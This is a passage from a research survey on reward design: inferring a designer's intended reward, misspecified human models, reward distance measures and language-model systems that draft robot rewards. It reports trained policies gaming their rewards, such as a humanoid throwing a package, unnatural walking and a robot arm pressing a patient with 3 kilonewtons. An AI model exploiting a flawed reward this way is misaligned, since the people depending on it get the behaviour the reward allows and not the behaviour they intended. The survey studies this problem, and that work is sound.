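The shift between development and deployment was mild. Both sets have the same road, number of cars and cones, and six features, but some arrangements are more frequent in deployment. If the two sets use the same grid, about a third of the development environments also belong to the deployment set, and a random sample of 64 candidates would contain about 21 of them. For Alice, this would be like tuning on a mixture of daytime and overnight flights and then moving to a route with more overnight ones. By contrast, her original tuning flights and the Lavaland training map did not include the troublesome feature at all.

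The experiments therefore test whether the program can find the instructive scenes in a large collection that contains them. Any company with millions of miles of recorded driving faces this problem. The experiments provide no evidence about hazards missing from the collection.

The simulated designer was also much less reliable than the program assumed. The inference used $\beta=1$, while the designer's $\beta$ was 0.1 divided by the number of environments she was designing for. Suppose she chooses between two proxies, one of which earns 4 more points of true reward in every environment. She picks the better one 60% of the time, regardless of the number of environments. With $\beta=1$, she would pick it 98% of the time with one environment and more than 99.99% with three.

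It is encouraging that the method worked with such an inaccurate model of the designer. But He and Dragan say they added the noise because, without it, the proxies quickly approached the true reward once there were several environments. A more careful designer would have needed less help, so the method's advantage over taking her proxy literally would probably have been smaller.

They also simulated only one set of true weights. The significance test covers variation in starting points and in the designer's random errors, but it doesn't show that the method would work equally well for a designer with other priorities. The later *CRED* experiments were more thorough in this respect, using ten simulated people with deliberately different preferences in each of three tasks.

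Both of the alternative methods were easy to beat. The random method uses a revision on whatever scene comes up, even if the current reward already handles it well, whereas an unassisted designer revises only after something goes wrong. A fairer simulation would draw random scenes until one produced bad driving and count how many the designer had to watch. Always choosing the most crowded scene is also unrealistic, because an engineer who had just fixed one traffic jam would be unlikely to choose a nearly identical one next.

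The experiments also didn't include any other active-learning method, although several would have been suitable. For example, a program could have chosen the scene with the highest expected regret. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) proposes another criterion: learning the reward only up to differences that matter for the resulting behaviour. The driving results support choosing scenes by information gain over choosing them blindly or by how crowded they are, but they don't show whether information gain is the best criterion.

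### From flawed rewards to flawed policies

*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) looks for failures in a trained robot before deployment. It cites assisted reward design as an example of active learning, but it keeps the reward fixed and searches for weaknesses in the robot's policy. The robot is a simulated arm that scratches an itch on a seated person's arm. Only the person knows where the itch is, and the robot loses reward for touching them anywhere else.

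The robot learned by practising with a simulated person and succeeded nearly every time. Real people move differently, and almost any robot will fail if its partner flails about wildly. The interesting failures are those that ordinary movements cause. The researchers' method, RIGID, therefore trains a second simulated person, with policy $\pi$, to maximise

$$-R(\pi_R,\pi)-\lambda\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_H)$$

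where $R$ is the reward the robot earns with its policy $\pi_R$, and $D$ measures how far the new person's movements depart from those of the original simulated person, $\pi_H$. A neural network estimates $D$ by learning to tell the two apart, using ten minutes of recorded movement. At $\lambda=0$ the new person does anything that makes the robot fail. At a high $\lambda$ they move almost exactly like the original.

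Varying $\lambda$ between these extremes produces a curve, the natural-adversarial frontier, which shows the worst failure found at each level of naturalness. The area under the curve summarises how fragile the robot is, and a smaller area is better. Computing one curve takes 54 training runs and 648 hours of processor time.

To see whether people could find anything worse, He and colleagues had eight novices work with two of the robots in virtual reality, then had one of the researchers try to make the robots fail. All the movements they tried fell inside the frontier, meaning that RIGID had found equally natural movements that did more harm. The researcher also found it easier to break the robot that was more fragile according to the curve, since extending an arm was enough to send it into an unstable spin.

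The researchers then trained the robot further on a mixture that included the failures they had found, and compared this approach with two existing ways of making robots more robust.

| How the robot trained | Area under the frontier | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| With several simulated people | 0.584 | 83% |
| With a learned model of varied human behaviour (PALM) | 0.668 | 95% |
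| Standard, then more training on the failures found | 0.473 | 100% |

Extra training on the failures improved robustness without reducing success. The comparison is not quite fair, because the robot practised on the kind of movement that the measure tests for. Another limitation, which He and colleagues acknowledge, is that "natural" means close to the simulated person's movements. However, 15 novices judged RIGID's movements to be about as close to the originals as real users' movements with the same score.

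RIGID deals with one weakness of the driving work. He and Dragan's generator includes unlikely scenes, such as a car driving straight into a cone, and they list the lack of realistic environments as a limitation. RIGID's measure of naturalness lets the designer set such scenes aside. But RIGID can't detect a mistake in the reward, because it uses the reward to decide what counts as a failure. He and colleagues found such a mistake before they started, and rewrote the task's original reward by hand because it didn't fully penalise the robot for swinging its arm about or making unwanted contact.

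### Replications and real robots

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the driving experiments or a use of assisted reward design on a physical robot. In the closest later work, the person provides a different kind of input.

*CRED* is the most closely related work, and its user study offers some support for choosing environments carefully. Each of the 25 participants answered six questions per task for each method. On a delivery task where the robot was meant to avoid asphalt roads, the rewards learned with CRED had a median correlation of 0.78 with the target reward, compared with 0.57 for random trajectories in random environments. On the tabletop task, the two methods did not differ significantly. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer. In simulation, however, random trajectories in random environments did better than CRED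 on the delivery task, partly because they didn't have to reach the goal and so were more varied.

*CRED* ran the learned rewards on physical robots, but people had given their answers by looking at simulated paths, and the accuracy figures come from comparing formulas. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), participants gave corrective demonstrations to a real Franka robot arm under different conditions. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations without any context, and in another it first acted out its current reward to show them what it did wrong. The study was designed to test whether people give more useful corrections when the robot also explains which features its reward has failed to capture. The same question applies to assisted reward design, where the designer sees the car misbehave and has to work out for herself which weight to change.

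## When the model of the designer or the list of features is wrong

In He and Dragan's simulated tests, the program's list of features included everything that mattered, and the simulated designer chose her rewards by the formula the program used to model her, only less reliably. A real designer may choose differently, or care about something that nobody measures. Either problem can lead the program to assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

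### Misjudging what the designer could have written

The designer model compares a proxy with the others the designer could have written, so the program needs the right list of alternatives. Suppose the first version of Alice's tool lets her set only the penalty for a stop. Her development set contains the $10 overnight flight and the $12 daytime flight, both nonstop. The tool buys the overnight flight whatever penalty she enters, so her entry doesn't show how she feels about flying overnight.

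Later her team adds a setting for overnight flights, and the program reinterprets her old entry as if she had always had that setting. It considers three candidates with equal priors. Under A she doesn't mind flying overnight, under B she would pay $3 to avoid it, and under D she would pay $3 extra for it because it saves a hotel bill. B is true. If $\beta=1$ and half of the alternatives the program assumes she had would have led to buying the daytime flight, the posterior is as follows.

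| Candidate | Right list of alternatives | Wrong list, one environment | Wrong list, three such environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no penalty | 33% | 41% | 41% |
| B: penalty of 3 | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| D: bonus of 3 | 33% | 46% | 58% |

After three environments, the average weight is a bonus of about $1.70 for flying overnight. If the program must then choose between an $11 overnight flight and a $10.50 daytime flight, it buys the overnight one. That flight has a true cost of 14, so the regret is 3.50. A program that took her original proxy literally would have bought the cheaper daytime flight, with zero regret.

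Worst-case planning would still protect her if the sampled candidates included B. But after ten such environments, B has a probability of less than two in a million, so the sample will almost certainly leave it out.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in the flashy packet. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheap ones will infer that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. In their experiments, a simulated person demonstrated the best path available to her through a grid with lava and a goal, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set of paths. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the right set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

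| Who had the best path available? | The robot's set, compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Too small | 0.04 |
| Both | Too large | −0.04 |
| Both | Some paths missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's set contained it | Too large | 0.23 |
| Only the robot's set contained it | Some paths missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change the robot's behaviour. A few cases of very high regret account for the high average in the last row, where the largest regret was 24.7. The worst inferences happen when the person's choice is the worst path in the robot's set. In one example, both of the person's paths were bad and she picked the one with slightly less lava. Every other path in the robot's set was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that she wanted long walks through lava.

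Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that the person chose from a large set of options, because a large set will usually contain something worse than what the person chose. This works only if the person had at least two options. Alice had only one, so the extra alternative the robot assumed made her purchase look like a preference. In their test of a realistic bias, where the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, the robot's set was also too large, and the regret was 0.67. In reward design, a team can avoid much of the problem by recording which settings the designer had available at each revision.

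### How accurate does the model have to be?

A program can have the right list of alternatives and still be wrong about how the designer chooses among them. Research on inferring rewards from people's actions is mixed on how much this error matters.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) begins by showing that, if actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations it is possible to construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the program gets badly wrong. However, the example is very contrived, because the person departs from the model at precisely the actions in the data.

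Their positive result rules such people out by assuming that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters $\theta$. Roughly, once an increase in some parameter has made an action less attractive, a further increase can't make it attractive again. In that case,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\right]\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})\right]$$

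The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred parameters. On the right, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the person's action probabilities are from the model's, and $c$ is larger when the probabilities respond more sharply to the reward. Halving $D_{\text{KL}}$ halves the bound. Hong and colleagues show that the assumption can fail even in a simple navigation problem.

They also tested the idea on people. Ten volunteers flew a simulated spacecraft toward a landing pad off to one side, and many of their flights crashed before reaching it because the volunteers misjudged gravity. The program had to infer where the pad was. Its error fell as the researchers gave it more accurate models of how people fly, and there was no sign that a small remaining inaccuracy could ruin the answer. But the pad's location is a single number, and a driving reward has at least six.

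Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked instead what a program can guarantee with unlimited data. A program that assumes people act perfectly loses its guarantee if they deviate from this at all. One that uses the usual exponential model learns a reward with the right optimal behaviour as long as the person takes the best actions more often than any others in every state. Random slips are therefore harmless in the long run, but habitual mistakes, such as Alice's failure to notice departure times, are not.

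In their analysis, a wrong $\beta$ does no harm, because choices depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the weights. A program that assumes a $\beta$ twice the real one infers weights half as large, which rank behaviour the same way. This may partly explain why He and Dragan's method still worked when the designer was much noisier than it assumed.

But the program must be able to rescale every weight. Suppose Alice's real $\beta$ is 0.5 and she repeatedly chooses between proxies that lead to the $7 nonstop and the $6 one-stop flight. She picks the nonstop 88% of the time. A program that assumes $\beta=1$ and fixes the price weight at 1 will infer a stop penalty of 3 instead of 5.

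Other parameters matter much more. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor, or in the assumed dynamics of the environment, can lead to a badly wrong reward. For discounting, the reason is a change to the reward known as *potential shaping*. Let $\Phi$ be any function of the state, and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ ranks its options exactly as before, because the additions cancel along the trajectory. A program that assumes a factor of $\gamma_1$ therefore can't rule out any reward with such additions. If an agent then plans with the correct factor $\gamma_2$, they no longer cancel:

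$$\sum_t\gamma_2^t\left[\gamma_1\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=-\Phi(s_0)+(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\sum_t\gamma_2^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and a $\Phi$ of 1,000 in one state, the agent earns a spurious 10 points, before discounting, each time it visits that state. $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, so any error in the discount factor, however small, can be unsafe.

Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure success. A reward $\varepsilon R$ and its opposite $-\varepsilon R$ are nearly equal when $\varepsilon$ is tiny, but they rank all behaviour in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues partly concede this, noting that an unfamiliar environment can amplify a small error in the reward.

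The two answers are compatible because one describes typical errors when there is little to infer, and the other describes the worst case when the reward can take any form. The car in He and Dragan's paper is closer to the first case, since its planner has an exact model of the dynamics and six features leave little room for potential shaping. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must include the true reward.

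Accurate modelling is still worth some effort. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases. The program inferred their rewards much less accurately when it wrongly assumed the exponential model than when it knew their biases. For example, if a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because she can't see the large one farther away, a program that assumes the exponential model takes this as evidence that she values the two about equally. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect some error to remain in any model of people, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

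### What behaviour cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate a designer's biases from her goals, however much of it is observed. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour.

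The designer model shows how this works, since

$$\exp\left(\beta\,w\cdot\phi\right)=\exp\left((-\beta)(-w)\cdot\phi\right)$$

A woman who dislikes stops and usually chooses well would write the same proxies, in every environment, as one who likes stops and usually chooses badly. The program rules out the second explanation only because it was built on the assumption that $\beta$ is positive.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both adds almost nothing to that length. Some of the shortest explanations are empty, such as that a person's only goal is to do exactly what she does. They argue informally that a realistic account of human biases would be much longer. They conclude that a program needs *normative assumptions*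 about what counts as a mistake, such as a positive $\beta$, and that these can't come from observation.

Reward designers already make strong assumptions of this sort, so a program is unlikely to infer that Alice loves stops. A milder version of the problem is more realistic. If Alice accepts a proxy that buys an overnight flight, she may not mind flying overnight, or she may not have noticed the departure time. Showing her more overnight flights won't distinguish these explanations if she keeps overlooking the time. Displaying it in large type might, but only if we assume that her choices reflect her preferences when the time is in front of her.

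Other ambiguities are easier to deal with. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which ones matter for which purposes in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Most are harmless if the agent stays in the environment where people gave the feedback, because all the rewards that fit the data lead to equally good behaviour. But the same ambiguities can become serious if the environment's probabilities change.

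Suppose Alice pays $5 to avoid a stop and, in development, 10% of passengers miss their connection. Several explanations fit her choices equally well.

| Explanation | Cost if she makes the connection | Cost if she misses it | Average cost, 10% missed | Average cost, 30% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes stops | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| She dislikes missing connections | 0 | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| She dislikes making connections | 5.56 | 0 | 5 | 3.89 |

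In winter, when 30% of passengers miss their connection, she has to choose between a $16 nonstop and a $6 flight with a stop. Under the first explanation, the flight with a stop is better because its average cost is 11. If the second explanation is true, its average cost is 21 and the nonstop is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity has no limit: a reward can agree with the true one on all behaviour under the old probabilities and still have any expected value in the states and actions where the probabilities have changed.

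A development environment with a 30% rate would resolve the ambiguity, because the two averages together determine both costs. The program can learn things from environments with different dynamics that it can't learn from different layouts. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback share this ambiguity when the environment is fixed, so adding environments should help more than adding new types of question.

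| What remains unclear | Do varied environments settle it? |
|---|---|
| Whether Alice counts in dollars or cents | No, but it never affects a choice |
| The weight of a feature that never varied | Yes, if some environment varies it |
| How a cost divides between outcomes that depend on chance | Yes, if the probabilities vary |
| Whether a choice was a preference or a habitual mistake | No |
| The importance of something the program doesn't measure | No |

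### Quantities that nobody measured

Suppose some connections require Alice to change airports, which she would pay $40 to avoid on top of the usual $5 for a stop. The program has no such feature. Her true reward is

$$w\cdot\phi(\xi)+v\,u(\xi)$$

where $u$ is the unmeasured quantity and $v$ is its weight. The program's candidates all lack the second term, so two one-stop flights at the same price look identical to it, even if one would send her across a city with her luggage. No question about $w$ can reveal $v$, because the posterior has no place for it.

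Her answers may still show that something is missing. Suppose she rejects a one-stop flight that is $20 cheaper than the nonstop because it requires a change of airport, and later accepts an ordinary one-stop flight that is $8 cheaper. The first answer suggests a stop penalty above 20, and the second suggests one below 8. With $\beta=1$, no single penalty gives the two answers together a probability above about six in a million. A program that only compares candidate penalties with each other won't detect this problem, and will rate a penalty of 14 as about 21 times as likely as the correct value of 5.

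*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that estimates how well its features can explain what a person does, and learns less from the person's input when they explain it badly. For Alice's two answers, the best-fitting $\beta$ is zero. A good program should treat that first as a sign of a missing feature, and only then as a sign that she chooses at random.

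Assisted reward design gives the designer another chance to catch the omission, because she looks at the behaviour itself and not just at its features. If the program shows her a purchase that involves changing airports, she can object and add the feature. However, the program can't search for such cases. If one environment in 20 contains a change of airport and the program's choices are unrelated to it, ten rounds have only a 40% chance of including one, and she still has to notice it.

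Once Alice knows that a feature is missing, she still has to express it as a number. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to teach a robot a feature by example. A person guides the robot from states where the feature is high to states where it is low, and a neural network learns to measure it. On a robot arm, this took less data than learning the whole reward from demonstrations. But the robot's raw data must contain the information needed to compute the feature, so Alice's program would need data on which airport each flight uses.

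### Deriving features from objectives

Shi and Knox's framework, from August 2026, is meant to get the list of features right before anyone sets a weight. The designer writes down everything she wants and asks why each item matters. For driving, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks are both ways to save time, so the objective becomes a short trip. She then chooses measurable outcomes for each objective. This process could catch an omission that tuning would miss, because Alice might think of changing airports when she asks herself what makes a trip unpleasant, but it still depends on her memory and imagination.

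The choice of measures can also introduce new errors. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration as a measure for avoiding collisions, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a pedestrian would score badly on it.

The next step removes redundant measures. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects and gives every quantity a cost, such as the expense of measuring it. A quantity counts as *covered* if she selects it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. An algorithm then finds the selection with the lowest total cost that covers every outcome she cares about. It treats the graph as a network of pipes and finds the lowest-cost set of points that blocks all flow from the original causes to those outcomes.

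For example, the number of stops and the length of the layover might both affect the duration of Alice's trip and her risk of missing a connection. If duration costs 1 to measure, the risk costs 10, and the two causes cost 1 each, the algorithm selects the causes because they cost 2 in total, while the outcomes cost 11.

This is efficient, but it replaces outcomes that Alice cares about with stand-ins. If delays become more common in winter, the same layover is riskier, but a reward based on layovers won't reflect the change. A weighted sum may also fail to express how the causes combine, since both very short and very long layovers are bad. Graphs that leave out a cause such as fog will produce an incomplete cover that looks complete.

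The last step sets the weights through comparison questions. Each question splits the weights that are still feasible, so the answers cannot contradict one another.

Shi and Knox present this consistency as an advantage, but it also removes the warning that Alice's contradictory answers gave. Their questions describe invented trips only by totals for the listed features, so they would never include a change of airport. Alice would answer consistently about ordinary stops, and the finished reward would still send her across the city to change airports. There is no evidence yet on how often people using the method remember every feature that matters.

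### Gaps in the development set

Sometimes the feature is on the list but never varies in the development set, as with Alice's daytime flights. Her answers then provide no direct evidence about its weight, so the prior determines what the agent does when the feature varies in deployment.

The team can detect this gap in its development set, unlike a missing feature, because the information gain of every available environment falls towards zero while the entropy stays high.

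Skalse and Abate show that a learned reward carries over when only the starting state changes, provided that every state is reachable. He and Dragan's driving scenes differ only in where the cars and cones start, but they don't meet that condition, because a car can't reach one arrangement of cones from another by driving. The designer therefore still has to see a variety of arrangements.

### Small errors and large regret

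Researchers who test these methods in simulation know the true reward, so they can ask how close the inferred one came. Comparing the weights directly is misleading, because doubling them all changes nothing. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used alternative called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any potential shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

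$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\right]$$

Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the researcher chooses. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards and converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 between rewards that differ only in scale, shaping or an added constant, and 1 between exact opposites. Calculating it exactly requires the reward for every possible transition, which is feasible only in small environments (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025). In larger ones, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples.

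The result depends heavily on which situations go into the comparison. For example, Alice's first proxy is price + 5 × stop, and her true reward adds 3 for overnight flights. Each purchase is a single step, so there is no shaping to remove. Suppose prices have a standard deviation of $4, half of the flights have a stop, and the features are unrelated.

| Share of overnight flights in the comparison | EPIC distance | Regret on the $10 overnight and $12 daytime flights |
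|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 1 |

A low distance therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, and *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of the EPIC type can guarantee it. Two rewards may agree on a large component that never affects a decision in the environment and disagree completely on a small component that does. They will then correlate almost perfectly but rank the agent's policies in opposite orders.

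STARC distances solve this by using the environment's dynamics to remove the irrelevant component of each reward before comparing them. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order in that environment. But a small distance in one environment doesn't guarantee a small one in another with different dynamics. Neither distance can be computed for a real designer, because nobody has written down the designer's true reward.

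Measuring average error on test data has the same weakness. If $\varepsilon$ is the average error of a learned reward over a set of test flights, and every flight makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the set, then for any choice between two of them

$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

Even if the reward's average error is only 10 cents, it could be wrong by $100 on the rarest flight alone if that flight is one in 1,000. An optimiser will buy that flight whenever the error makes it look like a bargain.

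*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for sequential decisions, a sufficiently small error in the learned reward function on the training distribution guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic distributions that still allow high regret. Keeping the agent close to a reference policy, as developers of language models often do, does not remove the problem.

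To guarantee a regret below $1, Alice's team would need an average error below a tenth of a cent. Testing more of the rare flights would be easier, because it raises $p$. A program that chooses environments for information gain tends to test more rare flights, but only those that its features can distinguish from common ones.

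## Language models that draft rewards and look for hard cases

If Alice asked a language model what people care about when they buy plane tickets, it would very likely mention overnight flights and changes of airport. A program that works only from her list of features can't suggest either one. Language models could therefore help with a part of reward design that the methods so far have left to the designer's memory and imagination. Researchers have used them to write and revise rewards and to invent situations in which a written objective gives a bad or unclear answer, mostly in separate lines of work.

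### Writing the reward as code

In the drafting systems, a language model takes over the designer's loop of writing, watching and revising. The model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several rewards as short programs. The system trains a policy on each one, keeps the reward whose policy does best and sends the model a report on it before the next batch. This is the search that Singh and colleagues described, with a language model proposing the candidates.

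Eureka, a 2023 system, established the approach. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one round of it, in which a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards. A policy trained on the best one succeeded 89% of the time, and a policy trained on the worst never succeeded. Eureka kept the best reward and gave the model numbers showing how each of that reward's terms, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. It did not show the model what the robot had done.

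Text2Reward, from about the same time, has an interactive version. A person watches a video of the trained robot and types what is wrong with its behaviour, and the language model revises the reward code. This is close to assisted reward design because the person reacts to behaviour instead of writing weights, but the system doesn't search for scenes to show her that would reveal problems with the reward.

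### A judge that watches the robot

Numbers alone may not show how a robot succeeded. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that has to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. With Eureka's rewards, the robot threw the package to the target instead. The paper's own system adds a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text.

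The model splits the instruction into subtasks, seven in this case, and writes a reward term for each. After the policy is trained, the model uses recordings of it to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each score. The system picks the reward with the highest average score. The model then uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the code.

In one round, the humanoid leaned its torso against the box instead of using its hands. The model gave the subtask "place both hands on the box" a score of 0.5 and rewrote the code to multiply the reward for moving the box forward by the lower of the two hand-contact readings. If the left hand reads 0.8 and the right hand reads 0, pushing earns nothing, whereas multiplying by their average of 0.4 would still reward it. A weighted sum of hand contact and speed can't require both hands to touch the box before pushing earns a reward.

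Lee and colleagues tested the system on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. They measured success with each benchmark's own test. To measure alignment, they used another model, GPT-4.1, to rate from videos how well the behaviour followed the instruction, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks and measure | Hand-written reward | Eureka | Reward Design Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
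| Tabletop: success | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Tabletop: alignment | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Humanoid: success | 0.08 | Slightly above 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid: alignment | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

On the package task, the policy was fully successful early in the search, when its alignment score was only 0.30. Later rounds raised the score to 0.68. Most of the gain comes from the visual analysis of the policy's behaviour. In a test on two of the tasks, adding this analysis raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. The subtasks added little further alignment but helped with success.

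The alignment figures deserve some caution because GPT-5 both wrote the rewards and evaluated them during the search, and an earlier model by the same developer gave the final ratings. Lee and colleagues report no human ratings. Averaging over subtasks is also a lenient way to choose a reward, since a policy that completes six of seven subtasks scores 0.86 even if the one it fails is keeping hold of the package.

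### Six methods under the same conditions

Each of these systems was tested in its own experiments, so it was hard to know which ideas mattered. The October 2026 benchmark in *A Bird's-Eye View* rebuilt 14 of them in one program and compared six on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth, CARD, trained four.

REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards and creates new ones from them, did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to the Reward Design Agent on the fourth, the humanoid tasks. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another. The original REvolve uses people's preferences between videos, but the benchmark replaced those with an automatic score.

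The researchers then took 30 design choices, from earlier papers and from their own ideas, and switched each one on in up to three of the methods. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy that earned the most during training under its own reward, instead of the last version
- summarising the feedback before the model reads it
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the model four turns of its earlier work

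With 30 comparisons, chance would make roughly one useless change look helpful, so it isn't certain that all four help. The other 26 changes had small or inconsistent effects. They are perhaps more informative, because they include several plausible ideas, such as giving the model the environment's source code or tips on reward engineering.

More rounds of feedback helped only on harder tasks. When Eureka was limited to 16 candidate rewards, results on seven of ten robot-arm tasks were about the same whether the model wrote all 16 at once or revised one reward 16 times. On the other three, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results.

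They also measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the simulator's own reward, which the model never saw. The drafted rewards were much closer to it than random rewards were, but revision did not bring them closer. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10. A closer reward did not lead to a better policy either. As Singh and colleagues' framework would predict, the search finds rewards that are good to train on, but this does not mean it recovers the designer's objective. A designer who reads the finished code to check that it expresses her priorities may be reading terms that survived because they sped up learning.

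### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the benchmark's researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method produced each one. They rated how fully the robot completed the task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group of tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
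|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple bodies run, hop or reach) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (a robot arm feeds, washes or scratches a person) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (a humanoid walks or crawls) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

In the last two rows, the score and the human ratings disagree for opposite reasons. In the assistive tasks, the arm often reached the person and seemed to help, but the raters couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right spot or how hard it pressed. In the humanoid tasks, the score rewarded movement that nobody would call walking. The 0.26 correlation comes from only two tasks, and nearly all the human ratings were close to zero, so there was little variation to correlate.

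Of 67 clips of walking and crawling policies, nine earned at least 75% of the reward that came with the simulator, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To check that the reward was at fault rather than odd training runs, the researchers wrote two policies by hand that hop facing backwards or rock in place, and both earned a comparable reward. In an assistive task where the arm scratches an itch, a policy that scored well on the simulator's reward at one point pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

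Only two people, both co-authors of the paper, gave these ratings, so we can't tell from them what people in general find natural. The two agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) and less well on naturalness (0.54). But we don't need ratings to know that 3 kilonewtons is too much force to put on a patient's arm.

The vision-language judge was least accurate on high-scoring clips, which show the policies that matter most. Its completion ratings for these clips differed from the benchmark score by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. The benchmark score can itself be fooled, so the judge may be right in some of these disagreements. Still, a system that selects rewards by such ratings gets a noisier signal as its policies improve. A person also noticed that the judge had been scoring clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers rendered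 those clips again.

### Tuned and tested in the same place

These experiments hardly test whether a drafted reward holds up in new environments. Lee and colleagues evaluate each policy in the environment it trained in. The benchmark also scores policies on the task the model wrote the reward for. On the robot-arm tasks, most methods chose their rewards with the same success measure later used to grade them. No experiment kept a finished reward fixed and then moved the agent to an environment that the search had never used.

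Some papers do mention unfamiliar conditions, but in a different sense. *RF-Agent* (2026), which describes another of the six methods, reports an "out-of-distribution" test in which the model writes rewards for two new tasks, such as making a four-legged robot lie on its back, to check whether it relies on rewards from its training data. In a similar check, *A Bird's-Eye View* found that two improved methods tuned on a few tasks also did well on the rest. DrEureka, a successor to Eureka, comes closer because the physics changes, although the robot's task does not. It has the model choose ranges for physical quantities in the simulator, trains policies across those ranges and tries them on a real robot.

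Some work without language models does properly separate development from deployment. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in a few environments, adjusts the extra reward terms according to the total plain reward the agents earn in separate validation environments, and tests the result in a third set. On simulated robots, the agents performed as well in the unseen environments as in training, while an ordinary agent did much worse in the unseen environments. The method assumes the plain reward is correct, so it can't detect anything the designer forgot to include. A team could test a drafted reward the same way if it had a trustworthy measure of success in the new environments.

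People still supply that measure, along with the instruction and the simulator. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) instead has the model derive its own performance measures from the task description, so the result depends even more on how someone worded that description. In the package task, the requirement to keep contact came from an instruction that Lee and colleagues wrote because the benchmark had no text. If the instruction had said only "move the package to the target", throwing the package would have been acceptable.

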